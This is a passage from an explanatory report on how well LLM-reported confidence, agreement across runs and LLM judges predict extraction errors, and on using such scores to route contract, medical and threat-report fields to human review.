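| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 89.8% | 0.620 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95.6% | 89.5% | 0.561 | 0.112 | 0.094 |

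Only Claude Opus 4.6's reported confidence predicted extraction quality better than a constant would. GPT-5.2's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence reports were of little use for finding wrong values.

Even Opus's AUROC is less impressive than it looks, because some fields were much harder than others. The models always got the paper's title right, but they got the software packages used to estimate the statistical networks wrong 27% of the time. Ranking the answers only by their field's error rate, as published by Simsa and colleagues, would give an AUROC of about 0.74. This is slightly optimistic because the error rates come from the same answers, but it is higher than the AUROC of reported confidence for four of the five models. A team with labelled examples could therefore do about as well as reported confidence by listing its most error-prone fields.

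The AUROC for GPT-5 mini may be unfairly low because the calculation leaves out "check" answers. GPT-5 mini answered "check" for 11% of fields, compared with 0.6 to 2.5% for the other models, so its AUROC misses some of the uncertainty it expressed.

Older models' reported confidence was a poor predictor of accuracy on medical text. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.124 between accuracy and the confidence that models reported in their answers about radiology reports. Grok rated its confidence at 10, the top score, for 69.2% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence at 9 for 84.0% of its answers.

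### Threat reports

Security companies publish long reports on cyberattacks, and defenders want to know who carried out each attack, which software vulnerabilities the attackers used and how they got in. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 full reports averaging 3,009 words. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma pointed out that earlier studies with precision of 83 to 89% had used single sentences or short paragraphs. On the full reports, GPT-4o's precision ranged from 87% for the names of attacking groups to 53% for their methods of attack.

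Mezzi and colleagues measured confidence only for GPT-4o, by multiplying the token probabilities of each extracted item. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, and adding worked examples to the prompt increased it for all four kinds of item. They didn't ask the model to report its confidence or measure how well the probabilities ranked correct items above incorrect ones.

*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) did both on the same collection of reports, using two low-cost 2026 models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. The models extracted attacking groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques. On the test reports, they found 81 to 98% of the entities in the reference, depending on the model and entity type, but only 6 to 34% of the entities they returned were in the reference.

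More than 97% of the reported confidence scores were between 80 and 100, so ECE was very high, at 0.53 to 0.94. A more expensive model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had the same problem, with an ECE of 0.63 to 0.94. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ECE of 0.13 to 0.28, which was based on token probabilities and a looser way of counting matches.

### What the errors were

Strict scoring accounts for some of the apparent overconfidence. The reference lists only the main entities in each attack, while the score counts everything a model returns. GLM returned an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per test report, but the reference never had more than two. A vulnerability that played a minor part in the attack therefore counts as an error even if the extraction is otherwise correct.

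To find out what the errors were, Qian took a sample of 360 extracted entities and weighted them to represent the full output:

| What the sampled entity was | Share of weighted total | Share of errors only |
|---|---|---|
| A background mention, unrelated to this attack | 65.6% | 75% |
| Part of this attack, but outside the reference's scope | 19.9% | 23% |
| Without support in the report | 1.2% | 1% |
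| In the reference | 12.7% | |

Qian describes the percentages in the middle column as shares of the false positives, but they also include entities that match the reference. The last column excludes those matches. By either calculation, models almost never invented an entity. Most errors were real names from the wrong context, such as a vulnerability that the same group had used in an earlier attack. In the contract, the equivalent error would be extracting the older agreement's fee.

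Two language models from other companies labelled the sample, and a third settled the hard disagreements. The first two had a kappa of 0.79 after Qian left out borderline cases. No person checked the labels. The annotators had to decide whether the report linked an entity to this attack. The extractors often got this decision wrong, so the annotators may have made some of the same mistakes. The ECE figures don't have this problem because they come from the human-made reference.

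Looser scoring wouldn't make the reported confidence accurate. If every entity the annotators linked to the attack counted as correct, about 30% of the output would be correct, but reported confidence averaged above 80%.

### Ranking by type of entity

Qian measured ranking by how much precision rose among the 30% of entities with the highest scores. Ranked by agreement over five runs, for example, DeepSeek's attacking groups had a precision of 50% in the top 30%, compared with 32% overall, a gain of 18 points. A third signal was simply how often the name appeared in the report. The table gives the gains on the test reports in percentage points:

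| Extractor and type of entity | Reported confidence | Agreement over five runs | Number of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, groups | 4 | 18 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, vulnerabilities | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek, techniques | 7 | 15 | −3 |
| GLM, groups | 32 | 23 | 34 |
| GLM, vulnerabilities | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| GLM, techniques | 8 | 16 | −6 |

Agreement outperformed reported confidence in five of the six rows, and in five of six on the larger set of reports that Qian used for development. GLM's ranking of groups was the exception both times. For DeepSeek, reported confidence no longer correlated with correctness after Qian controlled for the number of mentions.

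Counting mentions, which requires no model, was the best signal for groups, probably because a report on an attack keeps naming the attacker. It failed for techniques because reports describe them in ordinary words instead of using their official names. The best signal therefore depends on the field. In a contract, for example, counting mentions may work for the supplier's name, which appears throughout, but not for the notice period, which may appear only once.

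When groups were ranked by agreement, 11 of the first 13 were wrong, although the top 30% as a whole was better than average.

### Inserted sentences

Qian also added a false sentence to each of 45 reports and ran the two low-cost models again. Some of these sentences linked a made-up vulnerability or organisation to the attack, and others described a made-up vulnerability as unrelated to it.

| Inserted sentence | False link in DeepSeek's output | False link in GLM's output |
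|---|---|---|
| The attack used a made-up vulnerability | 95.6% | 100% |
| A made-up organisation was behind the attack | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| A made-up vulnerability exists but is unrelated | 26.7% | 4.5% |

Average confidence in the made-up entities was 98% for DeepSeek and 86% for GLM, about the same as in the real ones. Agreement between runs was also high. Qian concludes that people can use confidence to decide which output to review first, but not to establish whether the output is true.

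That conclusion is sound, but the first two rows are weak evidence about extraction quality. If a report states that the attackers used a certain vulnerability, a faithful extractor should return that vulnerability even if the report is wrong. High confidence is also appropriate if it refers to what is written in the document. An extractor can't tell from a contract alone that someone typed the wrong fee.

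The sentences about unrelated vulnerabilities are the fairer test because the report itself contradicts the extracted link. DeepSeek made the link in 12 of 45 reports, with an average confidence of 98%, and GLM made it in two. The numbers are small, but at least for DeepSeek, reported confidence did not help identify errors from background mentions, the most common kind in these reports.

### Why trivia results don't carry over

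Weak models don't fully explain why calibration is worse on extraction than on trivia. A DeepSeek Flash model had an ECE of 0.029 on trivia, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an ECE of 0.65 to 0.94 on Qian's development reports. No study has directly tested what causes the gap, but the tasks differ in ways that should affect calibration.

A model answers trivia questions from what it learned in training. A fact that appeared many times in the training data is likely to be both easier to recall and more familiar, so familiarity is a useful guide to whether the answer is right. In extraction, the page contains the right answer and many of the wrong ones. For example, it may show both the current fee and the fee from an older agreement, and a model can copy either easily. To report a useful confidence, the model has to assess whether the figure belongs in that field.

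The answer key may also follow rules that the model has never seen. Most trivia questions have one accepted answer, but the threat-report reference left out real entities that its makers considered secondary. An extractor can't predict these errors unless the prompt explains the rule. Better field descriptions should therefore improve both accuracy and how well reported confidence predicts it, though probably only up to a point. Simsa and colleagues wrote detailed definitions for their fields, and the best AUROC was still 0.767.

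Extractors also usually report many confidences at once, whereas a model answering a trivia question reports one. In the psychology study, each reply contained 18 values and 18 confidences. Goh and Mueller found that judges do better with one field per call, so extractors might too, but a ten-field contract would then take ten extra calls.

### Omitted values have no confidence

Every AUROC above covers only the values an extractor returned. Omitted values usually have no confidence score, so they can't lower the AUROC or raise the ECE. An extractor can therefore have excellent results on both measures while missing half of the values it should find.

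They can even improve as the record gets worse. In the contract example, the extractor's lowest confidences were 60% for the invented renewal clause and 70% for a right value. Suppose a more cautious version leaves out both:

| | Original record | Cautious record |
|---|---|---|
| Values returned | 7 | 5 |
| Average confidence | 81% | 88% |
| AUROC | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness | 5/7 = 71% | 4/5 = 80% |
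| Coverage | 5/8 = 62.5% | 4/8 = 50% |

Everything improves except coverage, because one of the two missing values was right.

Zhang, Jethani and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores*, had GPT-4 find the results of two memory and thinking tests in 722 clinical notes. For the more common test, medically trained reviewers judged its answers correct in 96.5% of notes but complete in only 85.0%. If GPT-4 had reported 96.5% confidence every time, its confidence would have been perfectly calibrated on average for correctness, but it would not have shown that 15% of the answers were incomplete. The true share of incomplete answers could be higher, since the reviewers started from GPT-4's answers and may have missed some of the same results.

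An extractor may also return nothing for a field. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026), neither model tested returned any values for disease location, disease behaviour or family history of cancer, although the reference had them. An AUROC for extracted values would leave out missing values, so those three fields would not affect it.

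For a fixed field, the remedy is to ask how confident the model is that the field should be empty, since a low score points to a possible omission. CONSTRUCT scores empty fields in a similar way. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, a shopkeeper phones to report a customer's fall, and the extractor leaves the policy details empty. CONSTRUCT scores the empty field at 0.95 because the caller never mentioned a policy.

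Confidence is harder to assign to lists, because a missing row doesn't appear as a null. One solution is to ask the model to give one confidence score for whether the whole list is correct and complete. Simsa and colleagues did this and counted a list as wrong if it lacked any item, so a missing item counted against a high score. But a single score for a 200-row table doesn't help locate a missing row.

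### A related judge can make confidence look accurate

Testing whether reported confidence predicts extraction quality requires knowing which extracted values are correct, and having a language model judge them is much cheaper than paying people to do it. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (2026) notes that several studies of extraction from research papers have had models assess their own output. But if the judge and the extractor make the same mistakes, the test can make reported confidence look like a much better predictor of accuracy than it is.

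Suppose the extractor takes the EUR 84,000 from the older agreement and reports 95% confidence. A judge from the same model family reads the contract, makes the same mistake and accepts the figure, so the test counts a confident error as a confident success. Elsewhere, an awkwardly worded clause leads the extractor to report 60% for a value that is actually right. The judge has trouble with the same clause and rejects the value, so the low confidence looks justified. Across 100 fields, the result might look like this:

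| Reported confidence | Fields | Right according to people | Right according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85 | 70 | 85 |
| 60% | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Reported confidence predicts the judge's verdicts with an AUROC of 0.97, but it predicts people's labels with an AUROC of only 0.56, slightly better than chance. Having the same passages be easy or hard for both the judge and the extracting model is enough to produce this gap, even if the judge doesn't see the confidence or favour output from its own model family.

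In a related check in Qian's study, each low-cost model reviewed its own extracted entities and decided whether they were related to the attack. DeepSeek accepted 93.3% of the right entities and 92.5% of the wrong ones that the report mentioned. Going by its verdicts, more than nine in ten of these entities would be right, and reported confidence of 80 to 100% would seem well calibrated. But according to the reference, no more than about a third of its entities were right for any type. GLM judged its own output better, accepting 87.1% of the right entities and 50.1% of the wrong ones.

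*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) is hard to interpret for the same reason. Shrestha and Kim used GPT-4.1's token probabilities to measure its confidence, which was mostly too low on 1,000 drug labels and too high on 100 radiology reports. They attribute this to differences between the documents, but the scoring method also changed. GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, judged the drug-label extractions and gave 97.7% of them full marks. For the radiology reports, an extracted term had to match physicians' annotations exactly, and 79.8% did.

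The scoring alone could produce this reversal, because a lenient judge makes a model look underconfident and strict matching makes it look overconfident. But the judge gave full marks to only 74.3% of the extractions about use in children, where GPT-4.1's confidence was too high, so it wasn't lenient throughout. The documents may therefore matter too, but the study can't separate their effect from that of the scoring. Having physicians label a sample of the drug-label extractions would help separate them.

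### A test of reported confidence

A sound test needs a confidence for every empty field and labels that don't come from a model:

1. Have people label randomly drawn documents blind, as for checking a judge, and mark absent fields too.
2. Have the extractor return a confidence with every value and every null. For a null, the confidence is the chance that the document has no value for that field. For a list, it is the chance that the list is right and complete.
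3. Compare the output with the reference using rules, and have people settle differences in wording without seeing the confidence.
4. Calculate AUROC and ECE separately for filled fields and nulls, and report coverage beside them.
5. Compare reported confidence with agreement over repeated runs and with each field's error rate on other documents.

The contract record has three nulls. Suppose the extractor reports a 90% chance that the contract has no notice period, 60% for the liability cap and 95% for late-payment interest. Only the interest field should be null, and its confidence is higher than that of the two wrong nulls, so AUROC for the nulls is 1. But someone who reviewed only nulls with confidence below 80% would still miss the error in the notice period.

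Comparing reported confidence with field error rates shows whether the confidence adds anything to what the team already knows. If an extractor often gets renewal clauses wrong but rarely gets start dates wrong, it can get a good AUROC just by reporting lower confidence for every renewal clause. Calculating AUROC within each field removes this effect, because it compares renewal clauses only with other renewal clauses.

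The number of errors limits the test's precision. Kumar's 71 wrong fields gave a margin of about ±0.07, and halving it would take roughly four times as many fields, about 280 of them wrong. The margin should be calculated by resampling whole documents, as in tests of a judge. Omissions need a separate sample, since an extractor may make many wrong entries but leave few fields wrongly empty.

A team that plans to use a judge later can run it on the same values and calculate AUROC again from its verdicts. If reported confidence has an AUROC of 0.65 against people's labels and 0.85 against the judge's, the judge's verdicts are inflating the result, and the team shouldn't use them to test confidence on new documents.

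## Using confidence and judge scores to decide what people review

A high score doesn't prove that a value is right, but scores can help people spend their time where the errors are. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Score every field, including the empty ones, by reported confidence, a judge or both.
2. On labelled documents, find the lowest threshold at which the accepted fields are accurate enough.
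3. Send every field below the threshold to people.
4. Have people check a random sample of the accepted fields.
5. Set the threshold again for each new type of document.

### A thousand fields in three bands

Suppose an extractor fills 1,000 fields and gets 120 wrong, and its scores sort the fields into three bands:

| Score | Fields | Errors | Error rate | Reviews per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
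| High | 500 | 10 | 2% | 50 |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% | 10 |
| Low | 200 | 80 | 40% | 2.5 |

A team with time for 200 reviews finds 80 errors in the low band, compared with about 24 if it picks fields at random:

| What people review | Errors found | Automated share | Error rate among automated fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 12% |
| 200 random fields | about 24 | 80% | about 12% |
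| Low band | 80 | 80% | 5% |
| Low and middle bands | 110 | 50% | 2% |

The 5% error rate is an average over a very good band and a mediocre middle band, where more than 5% of fields are wrong. If a review costs EUR 1 and a wrong value costs EUR 20, reviewing saves money wherever the error rate is above 5%. The team should then review the middle band too, even if its target for the automated fields as a whole is 5%.

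### Error rate against automated share

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows this trade-off for image recognition by plotting the error rate among automated items against the share of items automated, which this literature calls "coverage". On the same kind of curve for the 1,000 fields, the error rate is 2% at 50% coverage, 5% at 80% and 12% at 100%.

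Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, reduce the curve to one number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the average error rate over all possible cut-offs:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (error rate among the k highest-scoring items), for k from 1 to n

A lower AURC is better. If the order within each band is random, the AURC for the 1,000 fields is about 0.039. A random ranking of all the fields would have an AURC of 0.12, the overall error rate, and a perfect ranking, with all the errors last, would have 0.0075. Since the perfect ranking's AURC depends on the error rate, Geifman and colleagues subtract that AURC from the measured one to get the excess AURC, which is about 0.031 here.

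On the invoices that Kumar tested, 26.6% of fields were wrong. Ranking the fields by reported confidence gave an AURC of 0.146, and ranking them by agreement over five runs gave 0.138. Both were only about halfway from a random ranking (0.266) to a perfect one (0.039).

### Setting the threshold

AURC covers every cut-off, but a team uses only one, and scores with the same ranking power can differ widely there. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, scored 10,705 answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, nearly all to questions about a given passage. The model got 81% right. The last column shows how many answers each score could automate with at least 95% of them right:

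| Score | AUROC | Automated at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Classifier trained on the text, best of three | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Classifier trained on the text, worst of three | 0.80 | 9.0% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| The same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Reported confidence | 0.57 | 0% |

Reported confidence took only 8 distinct values, and the judge's score took only 13. A threshold has to accept or reject all the items that share a score, so a large group with too many errors leaves no usable cut-off. A larger model would probably report better confidence, but its scores could still bunch at a few values.

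Choosing a threshold also requires labelled data that was not used to fit the score. In *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, Gurram (2026) trained a classifier to score fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from shop receipts, aiming for at most 10% errors among the accepted fields. When the score and threshold were fitted on the same fields, the error rate on new receipts was 12.7%, and it exceeded the target in 38 of 40 random splits of the data. When separate receipts were used for each step, the error rate was 9.2%. The share of fields accepted without review also fell, from 41.6% to 26.6%, but the larger share had come from a threshold too loose to meet the target.

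### Recalibration

Recalibration turns scores into realistic probabilities using labelled data. Logistic regression, also called Platt scaling when used this way, fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

probability right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × score + b)))

Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases. It starts with the share of correct extractions at each score and merges neighbouring scores wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower probability. It can follow more irregular patterns, but usually needs more labels.

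If the extractor had reported 95%, 90% and 85% for the three bands, isotonic regression would change these to 98%, 90% and 60%. Expected calibration error (ECE) would fall from 0.065 to zero on those fields, but the same 200 fields would still have the lowest scores. If the extractor had reported 95% for every field, recalibration would change every score to 88%. ECE would again fall to zero, but the team would still have to pick its 200 fields for review at random.

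Rescaling real scores also lowers ECE with little or no change in AUROC. Platt scaling cut ECE for Alves and Vermeersch's best classifier from 0.22 to 0.006 and left AUROC unchanged. After rescaling, every score they tested had an ECE of 0.020 or less, including reported confidence, which could not be used to automate any decisions at 95% accuracy. For Kumar's classifier, isotonic regression cut ECE from 0.199 to 0.034, while AUROC fell from 0.928 to 0.926.

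### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that looks good on labelled fields may have been lucky. Conformal methods add a safety margin and, in return for an assumption about the data, limit the error rate on new fields. One common rule chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies:

(1 + errors among accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ target error rate

With a target of 5%, accepting the top two bands of the 1,000 fields gives 41/801, or 5.1%, which is just too high. Accepting only the top band gives 11/501, or 2.2%. The fields in a band all have the same score, so the rule can't accept part of a band, and it automates 500 fields instead of 800.

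This rule controls the error rate only on average, so a particular batch can exceed the target. A stricter method, Learn-then-Test, runs a statistical test on each candidate threshold and keeps only those whose error rate is below the target with high probability. Gurram compared the two approaches on 13,859 receipt fields, only 49.0% of which matched the answer key, again with a target of 10%:

| Method | Fields accepted | Errors among accepted |
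|---|---|---|
| Conformal rule, on average | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| Learn-then-Test, treating fields as independent | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| Learn-then-Test, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Learn-then-Test, by whole document | 6.0% | 2.0% |

The first row uses a better score than the others, so the guarantee explains only part of the difference. The first row's error rate exceeded 10% in 47.5% of the random splits. Only the last row's assumptions fit the data, because errors cluster within receipts, but it leaves 94% of fields for people to review.

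The answer key also made the extractor look worse than it was. When three people checked accepted fields from the first method, they found only 1.3% wrong. An answer key that is too strict raises the threshold, so many correct fields are sent to review.

All these methods assume that new documents resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the labelled and new items must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Shrestha and Kim warn that this condition may fail even within one kind of medical document if some drugs or report formats are harder than others. An error-rate guarantee for all contracts together also allows a much higher rate on scanned contracts.

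Neither recalibration nor conformal methods can separate tied scores. If scores bunch together, conformal methods can meet the target only by sending nearly everything to people for review. When Gurram removed one of the signals used to compute a score, the number of distinct values fell from 1,702 to 257 in one test, and the share of fields that Learn-then-Test could accept fell from 3.0% to 0.1%.

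Some conformal methods instead set the threshold to flag a chosen share of the wrong extractions, as *Relational Deep Dive* (2025) does for querying unstructured documents. This limits how many errors go unreviewed, but people may have to check many correct values too.

### Routing in practice

*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies of routing that measure how much work it saves. It describes a system in government use in Bangladesh. A small model trained on about 130,000 pages drafts each record, and a person checks the draft against the scan. Each page's score is the lowest probability the model gave to any token in the values it extracted. Pages scoring at least 0.99 get a quick check, and the rest get a full review.

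Of 5,122 register index pages from villages outside the training data, 52.8% qualified for a quick check, and 99.3% of those were completely correct. The lowest token probability predicted well whether a whole page was correct (AUROC 0.946), because a single misread digit makes a plot number wrong. The probability of a field's first token did barely better than chance (AUROC 0.525), because the misread digit often comes later.

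Four operators then typed some pages from scratch and checked drafts of others:

| Pages | Speed-up over typing, index pages | Speed-up over typing, full records |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.0 times | 2.9 times |
| Quick check | 3.3 times | 4.7 times |
| Full review | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |

On index pages, most of the time saved came from having a draft, since even a full review was 2.9 times as fast as typing. Routing mattered more for full records. Accuracy didn't fall, as 59 of 60 checked index pages were right, compared with 56 of 60 typed ones. But the study was small and didn't test whether, after months of quick checks, people start approving drafts without looking at them.

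Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Map*, route some output past people entirely. GPT-5.2 reads descriptions of software vulnerabilities in cars and links each one to an attacker's goals and methods from a standard list. A logistic regression combines agreement over repeated runs with a judge's scores. On 58 recent vulnerabilities, the system proposed 185 links, of which 73 were right:

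| Threshold | Accepted automatically | Right among accepted | Sent to analysts | Right among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 125 | 67 (54%) | 53 | 6 |
| 0.38 | 83 | 60 (72%) | 95 | 13 |
| 0.74 | 49 | 43 (88%) | 129 | 30 |

In each case, the system put the other seven links on hold, and all seven were wrong. Heo and colleagues intend the strictest setting for links that enter a vulnerability register without further review. One in eight of the links accepted at that setting was wrong, with a confidence interval of 78 to 96% for the share that were correct. That is a high error rate for safety-critical records. Heo and colleagues didn't measure analysts' time or accuracy.

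Qian only simulated review of the threat reports. Ranking vulnerabilities by agreement put 96% of the correct ones in the first fifth of the queue, but the top of the ranking for attacking groups contained many errors, so a single budget or threshold for all field types would work badly.

An apparent saving may also depend on something people learn only by reviewing the output. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025), 76% of about 7,000 field checks by a language model needed no human intervention because they were either right or obviously wrong. But someone has to look at a check to know that, so 76% isn't the share of checks that can skip human review.

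Reviewers make mistakes too. If people correct only 90% of the 80 errors in the low band, 48 errors remain in the 1,000 fields instead of 40. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in companies, calculates how much review is needed under different assumptions. Lowering the reviewers' assumed success rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers accept wrong values, how often they change right ones, and how long they take.

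### When a judge adds to a confidence score

A judge is most useful where the extractor reports high confidence in a wrong value. Suppose a judge checks the 500 fields in the high-confidence band, which contain 10 errors. If it rejects six of the errors and 10 right values, people review 16 more fields, and the error rate among the remaining 484 falls from 2% to 0.8%. If it tends to miss the same errors as the extractor, and rejects only one of them and 10 right values, people review 11 more fields to catch one error, and the error rate among the remaining 489 is still 1.8%.

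The judge's false-accept rate over all fields can't distinguish these cases, because most errors are in the fields where the extractor reported low confidence, which people review anyway. A team needs to measure the rate among the fields where the extractor reported high confidence.

In Heo and colleagues' study, agreement between runs had an AUROC of 0.705, the judge's scores had 0.851, and the two together had 0.868. GPT-5.2 was both extractor and judge, so the judge doesn't always need to be a different model. But the judge had a different task here. It compared each proposed link with facts taken from the description, without access to how often the extractor had proposed that link. The study didn't test reported confidence.

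A grading model can also correct extracted values directly. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), the grading model received the document and the extractor's values, and could change those values. Its values matched the reference 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the extractor's.

Other judges repeat the extractor's errors, as DeepSeek did when it checked its own output in Qian's study. GLM's check of its own output was more useful. For attacking groups, combining that check with agreement raised precision in the top 30% by 41 points, compared with 23 points for agreement alone. A team needs labelled data to find out in advance which kind of judge it has.

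### A separate queue for omissions

The 5% error rate in the 1,000-field example covers only filled fields. If the extractor also missed 50 notice periods, people who reviewed every low-scoring value would find none of them. In the vulnerability study, 25 of the 98 correct links were never proposed, so analysts who reviewed all 185 proposals would still have missed about a quarter of the correct links.

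Empty fields need their own review threshold and queue. These can be based on the extractor's confidence that the field should be empty, or on whether a judge finds a value for it in the source. Empty fields take longer to check than filled ones, so reviewers short of time would tend to put them off if both were in the same queue.

When extraction misses an item in a list, it leaves no empty field to score. For lists, the review queue should therefore contain documents whose totals or row numbers don't match the record, and documents where a judge listed the items, checked them against the record, and found one missing from it.

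### What to review first

A small chance of an expensive error can matter more than a large chance of a cheap one. If a review always fixes the error, its value per minute is:

value per minute = chance of error × cost of error / minutes to review

Here are three fields from a contract, with invented chances and costs:

| Field | Chance of error | Cost of error | Minutes to review | Value per minute |
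|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | 2% | EUR 36,000 | 1 | EUR 720 |
| Renewal | 40% | EUR 2,000 | 5 | EUR 160 |
| Supplier | 10% | EUR 500 | 1 | EUR 50 |

By chance of error alone, the fee would come last. By value per minute, it comes first.

Recalibration helps order the queue when the chance of error is multiplied by cost, because that calculation requires realistic probabilities. Ranking by score alone requires only that the scores be in the right order. If the extractor reported 95% confidence in the renewal and nobody recalibrated that figure, the chance of error would appear to be 5% and the value per minute only EUR 20, below the supplier's.

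In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a formula that also accounts for how easily a reviewer can fix the error. They built 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and simulated reviewing 144. Ranking by risk alone and by the formula both caught about as many wrong answers as possible, but about 102 of those caught by the formula were fixable from the evidence, compared with 43 for risk alone.

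Despite the gain, the errors left unreviewed were more serious overall, because the formula ranked simple numerical slips above severe errors that were hard to fix. No people took part, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. A contract team should be careful about ranking errors by how easy they are to fix, since a reviewer who can't resolve an ambiguous liability cap can still stop the record and ask a lawyer.

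### Auditing the rest and resetting thresholds

Once the system is running, nobody sees the errors among the automated fields unless someone looks for them. If people check a random 150 of those fields and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of b that solves:

(1 − b)¹⁵⁰ = 0.05

This gives b = 2.0%. If 2% of the automated fields were wrong, a random sample of 150 would contain no errors only about one time in 20. With one error in the sample, the limit rises to 3.1%. The calculation assumes independent errors, so the 150 fields should come from 150 different documents.

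The audit sample has to include the highest-scoring fields, because routing by score doesn't send errors in those fields to reviewers. Reviewers should not know which fields come from the audit, or they may check those fields less carefully. Empty fields that the system accepted need a separate audit.

A new type of document needs new labels and a new threshold, even if the score still ranks answers well. When Alves and Vermeersch applied their best classifier to six other sets of questions, AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.83, but accuracy among the automated answers fell from 95% to 88% at the same threshold. A new threshold restored 95% accuracy, but only 20.7% of answers were then automated, instead of 62.1%.

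Smaller changes can matter too. The land registers all came from one district, yet in five of 15 villages fewer than 99% of the pages that qualified for a quick check were completely correct. Munim and colleagues recommend starting each new village with a stricter threshold and auditing the pages that get a quick check. A company that starts receiving contracts from a new supplier could do the same.
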